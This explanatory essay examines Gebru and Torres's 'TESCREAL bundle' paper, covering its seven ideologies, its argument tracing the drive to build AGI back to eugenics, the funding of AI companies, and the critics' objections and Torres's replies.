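# Gebru and Torres's "TESCREAL bundle" paper and the dispute over it

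## The paper, its authors and the seven ideologies

TESCREAL ("tess-cree-all") is an acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue in "The TESCREAL bundle", an April 2024 paper, that the seven overlap so heavily that they form one group with roots in eugenics. They think the group explains why leading AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most or all intellectual tasks, and why a field has developed to make it safe. They also argue that nobody can test the safety of a system that has no defined purpose, and that engineers should go back to building tools for particular jobs.

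### The authors and the road to publication

Gebru came to the subject from research on the harms of AI systems already in use. She co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit for Black researchers in the field, and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. According to The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?* (2023), Google then fired her after she refused to withdraw an unpublished paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as a counterweight to the large technology companies.

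In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres described spending ten years in the movement around these ideologies, much of that time on AI safety. Torres explained the reasons for leaving in a public conversation with Gebru on 28 July 2023, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Torres had begun reading scholars who were not white men, had found the philosophical arguments for longtermism weaker than expected, and had studied utopian movements that turned violent. Torres therefore knows the literature first-hand, but writes as a former member who now considers the movement dangerous.

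Gebru had the idea for the paper and approached Torres with a plan to write about eugenic thinking in the AGI movement. They soon found that every time they named an influential figure, they had to stop and list the movements he belonged to. Torres proposed the acronym "TESCREAL" to save words.

The acronym reached the public well before the paper did. Gebru lectured on AGI at Stanford in February 2023. Torres laid out the acronym in a Twitter thread that March, while the paper was under review, and explained it at length on 15 June in a Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. By then the Financial Times had used the word, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Some rebuttals therefore came before the published paper. Their writers were responding to a thread, some articles and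 talks, so some of their objections may not apply to the paper.

The paper appeared on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue that Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited for the online journal First Monday. In *Introduction for the special issue*, their preface to its seven contributions, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish about their own field. The issue grew out of that complaint. Burrell told Hendrix that she had gathered papers about power that were "not really finding a home", and that the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Metcalf called the process unusual and "supportive". He said that earlier reviewers had often found the papers too negative about the field or too quick to generalise about people, and he thought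 those reviewers were wrong because the papers rested on historical and sociological evidence.

Metcalf was speaking of the whole issue and did not say which complaint concerned which paper. But review by fellow contributors is a weaker check than review by strangers, and it is weakest on the point that earlier reviewers had raised. Publication in the issue does little to settle whether Gebru and Torres generalise too freely.

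### AGI, AI safety, existential risk and eugenics

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which examines how researchers and companies talk about AGI, begins by noting that the term has no agreed definition. Gebru and Torres quote four competing definitions, which appear side by side in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online summary of their paper. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, defines it as a computer that matches or exceeds the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, describe a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI in 2007, describe a program with its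 own thoughts, worries and feelings. A machine without feelings could meet OpenAI's definition but not Pennachin and Goertzel's. Superintelligence is a more distant prospect, which AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, defines as a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities beyond those of humans in most domains.

AI safety is work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, up to human extinction. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future. What counts as ruin depends on what one hopes the future will hold, and Gebru and Torres disagree with their opponents about this. Torres reads the term as covering any event that would stop humanity from reaching a "posthuman" utopia in space. In the conversation with Gebru, Torres supported that reading by noting that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined existential risk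 by reference to transhumanism, and a year later widened the definition to include utilitarian concern for total well-being. Many people who use the term today mean only that they want humanity to survive.

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling heredity. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that judicious marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race, and he coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Positive eugenics means encouraging people whom eugenicists consider "fit" to have more children. Negative eugenics means preventing the "unfit" from having them. Its best-known method was forced sterilisation, which California practised from 1909 to 1979.

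Gebru and Torres also divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, from Galton on, tried to change who reproduced, a method that takes many generations and that states often enforced. Second-wave eugenics is their term for later hopes of improving people directly through technology, which Torres dates from the arrival of genetic engineering in the 1970s. Its advocates usually present enhancement as an individual choice, which is why philosophers also speak of "liberal eugenics". Much of the later dispute is about whether a free choice to enhance oneself deserves the same name as a sterilisation programme.

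### The seven ideologies

Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, an organised movement followed in the late 1980s, and in 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay attacking the acronym, Ozy Brennan lists transhumanist hopes in terms that adherents would accept: indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical skill to rival John von Neumann's. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and treats the ideologies behind the next three letters as variations on it.

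Extropianism was the first organised form of modern transhumanism. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, and it lasted until 2006. More defined extropy, a word coined as the opposite of entropy, as a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and Extropians believed it could grow without limit if governments left free people and free markets alone. Torres said in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) that Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* was on the official reading list. Torres concedes that the movement is mostly defunct, but keeps the E in TESCREAL because its members and values passed into the other ideologies.

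Singularitarians expect the Singularity, a point at which technology changes faster than people can follow. In the most influential version, an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and repeated improvements soon produce something far beyond human intelligence. An Extropian named Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the Singularity would come in 2045.

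Gebru and Torres date modern cosmism from Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* of 2010. Goertzel foresees humans merging with technology, copying their minds into computers if they choose, and spreading to the stars, where they will re-engineer space and time. The word "modern" distinguishes this from the Russian Cosmism of the late nineteenth century.

The R in TESCREAL stands for rationalism, which concerns how people ought to think rather than what humanity might become. The term here means the outlook of the community around LessWrong, a site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and has little to do with Descartes. Rationalists believe that human reasoning suffers from systematic biases and that people can train themselves to reason better, partly by using probability theory. Many of them concluded early on that AI would matter enormously. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity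 Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000.

Effective altruists try to use evidence and explicit calculation to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. The Centre for Effective Altruism formed in Oxford in 2011 around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and initially focused on global poverty. One of the movement's characteristic ideas is that a person may do more good by "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job and donating the income) than by working for a charity.

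Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. The word dates from 2017. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves set out the view systematically in 2019. They defended a strong version, which holds that when judging an action, one may ignore its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years.

The case for that version is largely arithmetic. Bostrom considers a future with 10^52 lives, most of them digital minds in computer simulations. If that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, the expected number of future lives is 10^50. Lowering the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10^-20) would then save 10^30 lives in expectation, compared with the roughly eight billion people alive today. If one accepts the inputs and counts lives that might never exist as much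 as actual ones, almost any effort against existential risk will outweigh almost any effort against present suffering. Torres cares a great deal about future generations but rejects the calculation.

### Why the authors treat the seven as one group

An acronym that saves words commits nobody to much. Gebru and Torres go further and hold that the seven belong together. In the Truthdig article Torres appeals to descent: each ideology arose out of earlier ones and took its shape from them, so that one can think of the seven as "a single entity extended across time", beginning in the late 1980s. The comparison Torres offers is suburban sprawl, where towns grow into each other until nobody can find the borders. (Torres, in *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, moves the start to the early 1990s and gives Russian Cosmism as an older root beside eugenics.)

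Gebru and Torres also group the ideologies because they share members. Torres most readily cites Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the Singularity, is a close colleague of Goertzel, has strong ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. His Future of Humanity Institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that these people go to the same conferences and join each other's movements, and "that's why we made it, you know, one acronym".

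Gebru and Torres also say the seven ideologies share a vision of the future, in which advanced technology brings abundance, ends ageing, transforms the human species and fills space with trillions of people. They say this is true even of camps that seem opposed. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky expect advanced AI to kill everyone unless somebody stops it or makes it safe, while "accelerationists" such as Andreessen want it as fast as possible. Torres says that the two camps want much the same future and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone on the way there.

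Another reason is eugenics, since Torres classes transhumanism as a form of it and sees eugenic attitudes in nearly every ideology on the list. Torres also points to members' shared conviction that they are saving the world and to the influence the ideologies have gained in Silicon Valley. Gebru sees a habit of maximising some quantity of value in all seven, though she granted that the ideologies in the "REAL" half of the acronym, unlike those in the first half, do not have to be transhumanist. Torres agreed about the maximising but added that transhumanists, effective altruists and longtermists need not be utilitarians.

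Who counts as a member is less clear. In the same Truthdig article, Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". An effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong meets the second definition but may fall far short of the first. Globaia cautions that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies, and that the paper concerns the worldviews of those who set the goals and pay for the work.

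### Two arguments in one paper

The historical argument is about where the drive to build AGI came from. On DAIR's web page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the values that motivate "much of" that drive to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and they hold that eugenicists' prejudices persist among the people now building AGI. "Much of" leaves room for other motives, and Torres readily agrees that Microsoft and Google are also after profit. Whether the argument is right depends on historical evidence about who founded and funded what, what they believed, and whether those beliefs made a difference.

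The testing argument concerns engineering. Gebru and Torres call a system with no defined task or setting "unscoped", and say that testers have nothing definite to check it against. This argument does not depend on who wants the system or why. Even if historians showed that no AI company owed anything to transhumanism, an engineer would still have to say what a general-purpose machine is for before certifying it as safe. Nor would a sound safety test for such machines affect the historical argument linking Galton to Silicon Valley.

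## The historical argument: from eugenics to the AGI companies

Gebru expected to find eugenic undertones in AI when she and Torres began the paper. In the 2023 conversation that Truthdig published, she said she was surprised to find "a direct link to eugenics" instead. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists devised transhumanism, and that the people who turned it into a movement in the 1980s and 1990s kept the eugenicists' ambition and some of their prejudices. In their account, people from that movement then gave AGI its name, and those people and their friends founded or funded the companies that now want to build it.

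Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Most of the names, dates and quotations are matters of record. Gebru and Torres have to interpret them to turn a series of connections into an explanation of why companies want AGI, and some steps in their argument require more interpretation than others.

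### From Galton to the transhumanists

The early eugenicists had utopian hopes. Galton wrote a novel, *The Eugenic College of Kantsaywhere*, in which people must pass psychometric tests to have children, and Globaia lists H. G. Wells among others who saw eugenics as a way to utopia. But Torres writes in *Longtermism and Eugenics* (Truthdig, 2023) that California's eugenics programme sterilised about 20,000 people and that the Nazis studied it in the hope of repeating it in Germany.

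Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, connects this history to transhumanism. In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism" he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and he wanted it to do so by controlling "the mechanisms of heredity". Torres quotes an earlier Huxley text, from 1950, in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023). Huxley wrote there that if enough people came to believe in transhumanism, humanity would at last be "consciously fulfilling its real destiny". Torres compares this with the longtermist Toby Ord, who wrote seventy years later that humanity's task is to "fulfill our long-term potential" and that doing so would probably mean becoming something beyond today's humans.

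Globaia says Huxley developed transhumanism while he was president of the society, but both texts came before his presidency. This error doesn't weaken the argument, because Huxley promoted eugenics and transhumanism together and saw eugenics as a means to transhumanism. According to Torres, eugenics led to transhumanism because eugenicists were bound to ask why they should stop at humans if selective breeding could produce the best possible ones.

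Huxley's views on race fit Gebru and Torres's argument less well. Torres reports that Huxley, after watching the rise of Nazism in the 1930s, came to think that eugenicists should reject racism. Inheriting his programme did not mean inheriting other eugenicists' racial doctrines, so Gebru and Torres need separate evidence that those doctrines survived.

The connection is also weaker between Huxley and the Extropy Institute, which opened 31 years after his essay. Torres says that Huxley's idea "merged" with the methods of second-wave eugenics once genetic engineering and talk of nanotechnology had made it seem practical. The Extropians shared a word and an aim with Huxley. Tracing these is a reasonable way to write the history of an idea, but it does not show that the Extropians learned their transhumanism from eugenicists.

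The founders of the World Transhumanist Association knew that transhumanism resembled eugenics but denied that the resemblance went deep. The association's FAQ, which Bostrom mostly wrote, condemned the coercion in twentieth-century eugenics and rejected its "racialist and classist assumptions". The scholar Diane Paul answered such denials in general terms in 2007, observing that people who equate eugenics with compulsion make it easy for enthusiasts of newer techniques to say that their own projects are something else. Gebru and Torres also answer with evidence about attitudes.

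### Attitudes to race and intelligence

In 2022 Torres found a message that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, as a 23-year-old graduate student in London. Bostrom wrote that he liked the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and thought it true, since he believed that black people probably had a lower average IQ. He added that he did not dislike black people, but that most listeners would take the sentence for hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear. He was arguing that people on the list might welcome such bluntness but that people elsewhere might react badly. Torres wrote to everyone who had taken part in the thread, and one of them confirmed that the message was genuine.

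Another participant, who signed himself "Den Otter", wished for "the separation of the white and black races". A year later, a group of Extropians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent new students a pamphlet which claimed that women at the university were on average less intelligent and ambitious than men, and made the same claim about minority students. Torres acknowledges that some people on the list objected to Bostrom's message and to Den Otter's. Globaia quotes others who feared that the media would brand transhumanists "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi, etc."

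After hearing that somebody was searching the archive, Bostrom published the message himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he repudiated it completely, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it in 1996. He then asked whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, and left the question to people who know more about it. He also asked whether he supported eugenics, and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He does favour wide parental choice in genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

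Torres concluded that Bostrom had apologised for the slur but had not withdrawn the claim about race. Bostrom did reject the whole message, but he did not say whether he still thinks the claim might be true. According to Lifeboat Foundation's repost of *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024), fellow academics found his reply on eugenics evasive. Oxford investigated, and in August 2023 it told him in a letter, which he quotes below his apology, that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

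Effective altruists were divided. In *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023), the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". Oliver Habryka of LessWrong objected that the centre was claiming to speak for a community it did not accurately represent, and his comment was voted up to a score of 177. Under another forum post, *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, one commenter framed the issue as whether Bostrom should have to "lie about his view of an ambiguous evidence base". The exchange supports Torres in one respect, because it shows that at least some members in 2023 regarded a genetic explanation of racial differences as an open question, but it also shows that the movement's central organisation did not.

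Torres says that a single statement should not define a person's life, and gives more weight to what Bostrom wrote later. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, one of longtermism's founding texts, lists "dysgenic pressures" among them. "Dysgenic" is the opposite of "eugenic", and the worry was that intellectually talented people were having fewer children than others and that humanity might evolve to be "less brainy but more fertile". Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg repeated the claim about IQ and fertility in a 2017 chapter, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores and family sizes of white and non-white people. The 2002 passage does not mention race, but Torres infers a racial meaning from the fertility rates of the time and from the later chapter's citation of that comparison. The link to eugenics does not depend on this inference,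 since first-wave eugenicists had the same worry about intelligence and breeding and used the same word for it.

The evidence about effective altruism comes from Carla Cremer, a former member. In 2019 someone leaked her a document from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where some of the leadership were testing a way to score people at its conferences by "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. Candidates earned points for IQ only above 120, and those with an average IQ of 100 lost points. People who worked on AI scored near the top, while those who worked on poverty or climate change scored low. The staff planned to build a database of promising recruits and share it with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

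Cremer described a trial of the measure, and her account does not show whether the centre adopted it. A recruiter can also value high IQ without believing anything about race or heredity. The measure resembles eugenics in ranking people's worth to the future by a test score. Gebru and Torres consider this resemblance significant because eugenicists used IQ tests to sort the "fit" from the "feeble-minded".

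They also say that such attitudes are "pervasive" in these communities. Torres gives further examples, including a chapter in which Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took figures linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray. But Torres went looking for these examples, so they cannot show how common the views are. Torres also grants that some effective altruists and longtermists do not hold these views. The evidence better supports the claim in the Truthdig article on Bostrom that influential and respected members of these communities have expressed, promoted or tolerated them.

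### How AGI got its name and its early money

The ambition to build a machine with human abilities is older than organised transhumanism. The researchers who launched the field of AI in 1955 wanted machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities". After the field failed to deliver on its grand promises and lost funding, many researchers stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" for decades. Gebru and Torres examine who revived the ambition.

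Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", and Goertzel and Pennachin popularised it with their 2007 book. Goertzel was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, and he wrote that he wanted "transhuman AGI". Gebru had barely heard of him before she worked on the paper. Reading him convinced her that the link between transhumanism and AGI was direct, because he wanted AGI in order to create posthumans. Goertzel says this almost outright in his own writing. Extending the claim to the AGI companies requires evidence that their founders wanted AGI for the same purpose, or at least took the goal of building it from people who did.

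Gebru and Torres also point out that contributors to the 2007 book said general intelligence was an unpopular subject because of controversies that *The Bell Curve* had "stoked". This is weak evidence, because a writer can say that a book made a topic awkward without agreeing with the book.

The overlap of people and money is much easier to document. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Legg founded DeepMind in 2010. After that year's Singularity Summit, a singularitarian conference, Hassabis approached the billionaire Peter Thiel at Thiel's California mansion and secured his investment. Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who later co-founded two organisations devoted to existential risk, and Elon Musk also invested. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI. Former OpenAI vice-presidents founded Anthropic in 2021.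 Globaia took the sums below from the paper.

| Recipient | Source of the money | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (later MIRI) | Peter Thiel | over $1.6 million | donations, undated |
| DeepMind | Thiel, Musk and Tallinn | not given | early investment |
| OpenAI | Musk, Thiel, Altman and others | $1 billion | pledges at the founding in 2015 |
| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder | $30 million | grant in 2017 |
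| Anthropic | Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX and Alameda Research | $500 million | investment |

Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Globaia's timeline places Thiel's $1.6 million beside the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000, but the figure is undated, so it shows only that he was a large donor, not that he helped start the institute. The $1 billion for OpenAI was a pledge rather than a payment. Open Philanthropy's grant came two years after OpenAI's founding and equals 3 per cent of the sum pledged, so it cannot explain why the company exists. Globaia also lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Musk's later company, but that money went to the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation whose director advises xAI, so it does not belong in a list of funding for AGI companies.

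The most impressive sum is the $500 million for Anthropic, about 71 per cent of the $704 million the company raised within a year. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, supplied part of the rest. Gebru described Bankman-Fried as giving the money to the cause of preventing an AGI apocalypse or bringing about an AGI utopia. But FTX and Alameda were investing, and they may have expected a profit as well as believed in the cause.

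The record supports the claim that people from these circles were unusually important in the early years, when few others took AGI seriously. There is less support for their importance in the race that followed. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was twenty times FTX's stake in Anthropic, and Torres accepts that Microsoft wants profit. The technical methods also came largely from outside these circles. Gebru describes a "merger" of the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI with deep learning researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had worked for decades without belonging to any of these movements. Torres recalls that longtermists once struggled to get such researchers to think about superintelligence at all.

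In a later reference entry, Torres writes that the AGI race "emerged out of" the TESCREAL movement. The evidence for this is good if it means that the movement supplied early founders, funders and a goal. But the evidence cannot settle the stronger claim that nobody would be racing to build AGI today without transhumanism, because a list of who gave what does not show what other investors would have done.

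### Utopia and extinction as reasons to build

Gebru and Torres argue that fear of extinction has in practice encouraged rather than discouraged the building of AGI, and that visions of paradise and of doom are "two sides of the same coin".

The obvious reason to build AGI is the promise of paradise. If AGI would end illness and make everyone rich, then delaying it lets people die, and Marc Andreessen accordingly calls AI development a "moral obligation". The fear of doom gives particular people a reason to build it themselves. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the "default outcome" of an AGI with the wrong goals is doom, yet he still wanted humanity to build one with the right goals. Anyone who accepts this and thinks somebody will build AGI soon can conclude that the safest course is for careful people to build it first. Gebru paraphrases this attitude as "We are the ones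 who need to be the guardians."

The history of the AGI companies fits the paper's argument. Musk called AGI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and then helped to found OpenAI. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Three months later he founded xAI. (Gebru said in conversation that he announced it "the next day", but the paper gives three months.) According to Gebru, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because it was not effective altruist enough for them.

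Nobody disputes that people who warned about AGI also founded AGI companies, but their motives are harder to establish. Gebru suggests that Musk predicts an apocalypse whenever he cannot control the leading company. If she is right, rivalry explains his behaviour, and he uses talk of extinction to justify it.

Gebru and Torres count safety researchers as part of the race to build AGI because most of them still want it built. Torres says that longtermists pioneered AI safety to make sure that AGI turns out to be a "God" rather than a "demon". Jaiswal, summarising the argument, adds that treating AGI as a safety problem lets companies describe themselves as safety organisations while they build it and gather power. The funding offers some support for the argument, since Tallinn and Open Philanthropy paid both for work on existential risk and for companies or laboratories that pursued AGI.

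Yudkowsky is hard to fit into this argument because in 2023 he endorsed military strikes on data centres, if necessary, to stop AGI. Torres replies in Truthdig that even Yudkowsky has not given up on the utopia. When asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough must survive to leave "a chance of reaching the stars someday". The quotation is good evidence that he shares the accelerationists' hopes for the distant future, but he can share those hopes and still try to slow the race down. It is misleading to describe someone who wants to halt AGI as one of its builders. That description much better suits researchers who develop safety methods inside the companies.

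### Who took up the argument

Journalists took up the acronym before the paper was published. By June 2023, Business Insider, VentureBeat and the Financial Times had used or investigated it. Dave Troy, in The Washington Spectator, linked the ideologies to what he called Silicon Valley's "rightward turn" and judged them hostile to democratic government. The story of Bostrom's email had already brought the eugenics charge to a wider public in January 2023. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (2023) connected the email with criticism of his passage on "dysgenic pressures". After Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, The Guardian published an article about its legacy under the headline *Eugenics on Steroids*, a phrase Torres had used to describe longtermism.

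Other writers extended the argument to new areas but did not add evidence for the descent from eugenics. The novelist Charles Stross, in Scientific American in December 2023, traced the billionaires' plans to the science fiction they had grown up on. Neşe Devenot, who studies psychedelics, applied the acronym to financial and technology elites who promote psychedelic drugs as mental health treatments. In Devenot's view, they do so for profit, and their promotion benefits a project that increases inequality. The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) credits Torres with showing why longtermist reasoning is frightening, compares it to the way twentieth-century dictators used future utopias to excuse atrocities, and complains that longtermists' funders are rushing to build what they call an existential risk.

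The most ambitious attempt to build on this argument is Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), which accepts the genealogy and combines it with the work of Sylvia Wynter, a theorist in Black studies. Wynter argues that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as representing all of humanity, and that it defined him against Black and Indigenous people. Silva and Oduro infer that AI safety researchers don't take anti-Blackness into account when they speak of protecting "humanity", and that this omission stems from the field's intellectual roots.

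To test part of this, they classified the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, with the help of language models. They had stated in advance which results would contradict their argument. They found 2,182 papers on AI safety. Eight of these mentioned race, none made it central, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Among 254 papers that focused on race, three described racial harm as a matter of safety.

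How they sorted the papers explains some of this. Each paper could belong to only one class, and their definition of AI ethics included discrimination, while their definition of AI safety covered misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore be classed as ethics almost automatically. The definitions do not explain why so few safety papers mention race even in passing. That part of the finding is informative, but it does not establish a cause. Researchers who had inherited a eugenic outlook might produce these numbers, but so might engineers who had never heard of Galton and thought race was outside their field.

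## Objections to the historical argument, and the replies

Critics of the paper dispute whether the seven ideologies form one movement and whether a eugenicist intellectual ancestor discredits anyone alive today. Some also doubt that these beliefs explain why companies pursue AGI. Critics mostly do not dispute the paper's names and dates.

Many of the critics respond only to Torres. Brennan says in a footnote that the essay mostly concerns Torres, who has written far more on the subject than Gebru. The essay does not discuss eugenics, because Brennan moved a passage on it to a blog. It therefore responds to Torres's articles and barely addresses the joint paper's genealogy.

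### Whether the seven form one movement

Brennan grants that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite policies on AI, but both make assumptions that most people don't: that human minds are not special, that AI will do much to determine the future, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both want elections and the right to criticise rulers.

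Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can accept that AI might kill everyone without wanting to live forever or settle space.

In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, an essay posted on LessWrong, Torres later offered a stricter test of membership, under which a TESCREAList must want humanity to create a posthuman species, either by transforming people or by building AIs to replace them. Torres says that some effective altruists fail this test, and that Gebru may see the matter differently. The test is a clear improvement on Torres's earlier definition, which covered anyone with links to two of the ideologies. By adopting it, Torres also concedes much of Brennan's point, since a malaria donor who reads LessWrong no longer counts.

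In the same essay, Torres claims that "nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist". One commenter guessed that the figure was 5 to 10 per cent of adults there, and under 20 per cent of technology workers. Neither Torres nor the commenter cites a survey.

There is better evidence about effective altruists. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* draws on about 1,850 responses. Respondents split into two camps over whether the very long-term future matters most in doing good. On average they were mildly sceptical that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds. They would give about 37 per cent of the movement's resources to causes that help people in the near term, 35 per cent to longtermist causes and 24 per cent to animals. The question about digital minds comes closest to Torres's test, though someone could want posthumans without expecting them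 to be digital.

The most committed members fit Torres's description more closely. Highly engaged respondents gave longtermist causes 38.9 per cent, while less engaged respondents gave them 29.7 per cent.

In 2024, AE Studio, which works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), asked about 250 effective altruists for their own views and their guesses about the community's views. Respondents expected the community to rate AI risk among the most promising causes, but they rated global health and animal welfare higher. The sample may exaggerate the difference, because AE Studio surveyed technical alignment researchers separately. AE Studio also found that the movement's funding matches the guesses more closely than members' own views, probably because large funders such as Open Philanthropy care more about existential risk than ordinary members do.

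That finding supports Gebru and Torres's argument, which is about the people who set goals and fund the work. But the surveys show that "effective altruist" is a poor shorthand for someone who wants a posthuman future.

People who pass Torres's test but detest one another are harder to classify. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in 2026, doomers and accelerationists each partly blamed the other camp. Torres called such quarrels "family disputes" in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, because the two sides "share most everything else".

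Torres's fullest comparison is between Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist. By Torres's account, Verdon wants superintelligence as soon as possible and doesn't mind if it replaces humanity, provided it is conscious and spreads into space. Yudkowsky also wants superintelligence, but only once somebody knows how to give it human values, so that people living now can survive into the future it creates. Torres considers this the only significant difference between them.

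Brennan told Religion News Service that the camps also disagree about what AI will do. Andreessen expects it to change the world as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. Yet Brennan also said that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran," conceding that rationalists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are so similar.

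Both sides thus accept that the camps resemble each other, which gives a historian good reason to group them when explaining where their picture of the future came from. But the difference between the camps, which Torres calls small, includes whether eight billion people survive, and they would give opposite advice to a legislator deciding whether to allow a new AI model.

Cosmism has the weakest case for inclusion in the bundle. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist", and mocked the idea that he was colluding with them. One effective altruist defended the grouping because most of the labels fit both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but still called cosmism a stretch. Torres replies that modern cosmism is nearly identical to longtermism, except that longtermists base their plans for space on a more explicit ethical theory, and adds that Yudkowsky once hired Goertzel,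 who founded modern cosmism. Habryka may therefore know many people who hold cosmist views but never use the name. But if cosmism is so close to longtermism, including it adds a historical connection and very little doctrine.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL framework is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder" and that a movement so powerful and dangerous gives people reason to be upset. This addresses Lazar's complaint about tone but not the one about history. In the LessWrong essay, Torres addresses the history by challenging Lazar to explain how the race began without mentioning all seven ideologies. Even if nobody can, a history that mentioned only those seven could leave out university research on deep learning and the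 commercial plans of Google and Microsoft.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object from the left. In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of the ideologies and of the technology elite. But they accuse Gebru and Torres of drawing connections the way conspiracy theorists do, and of ignoring the progressive wing of each ideology. They want a left-wing futurism that corrects the ideologies' flaws, and they fear that wholesale condemnation discourages people from thinking about new technology at all. They made the case again in "Are We Living in Fast Times?", a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast that also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

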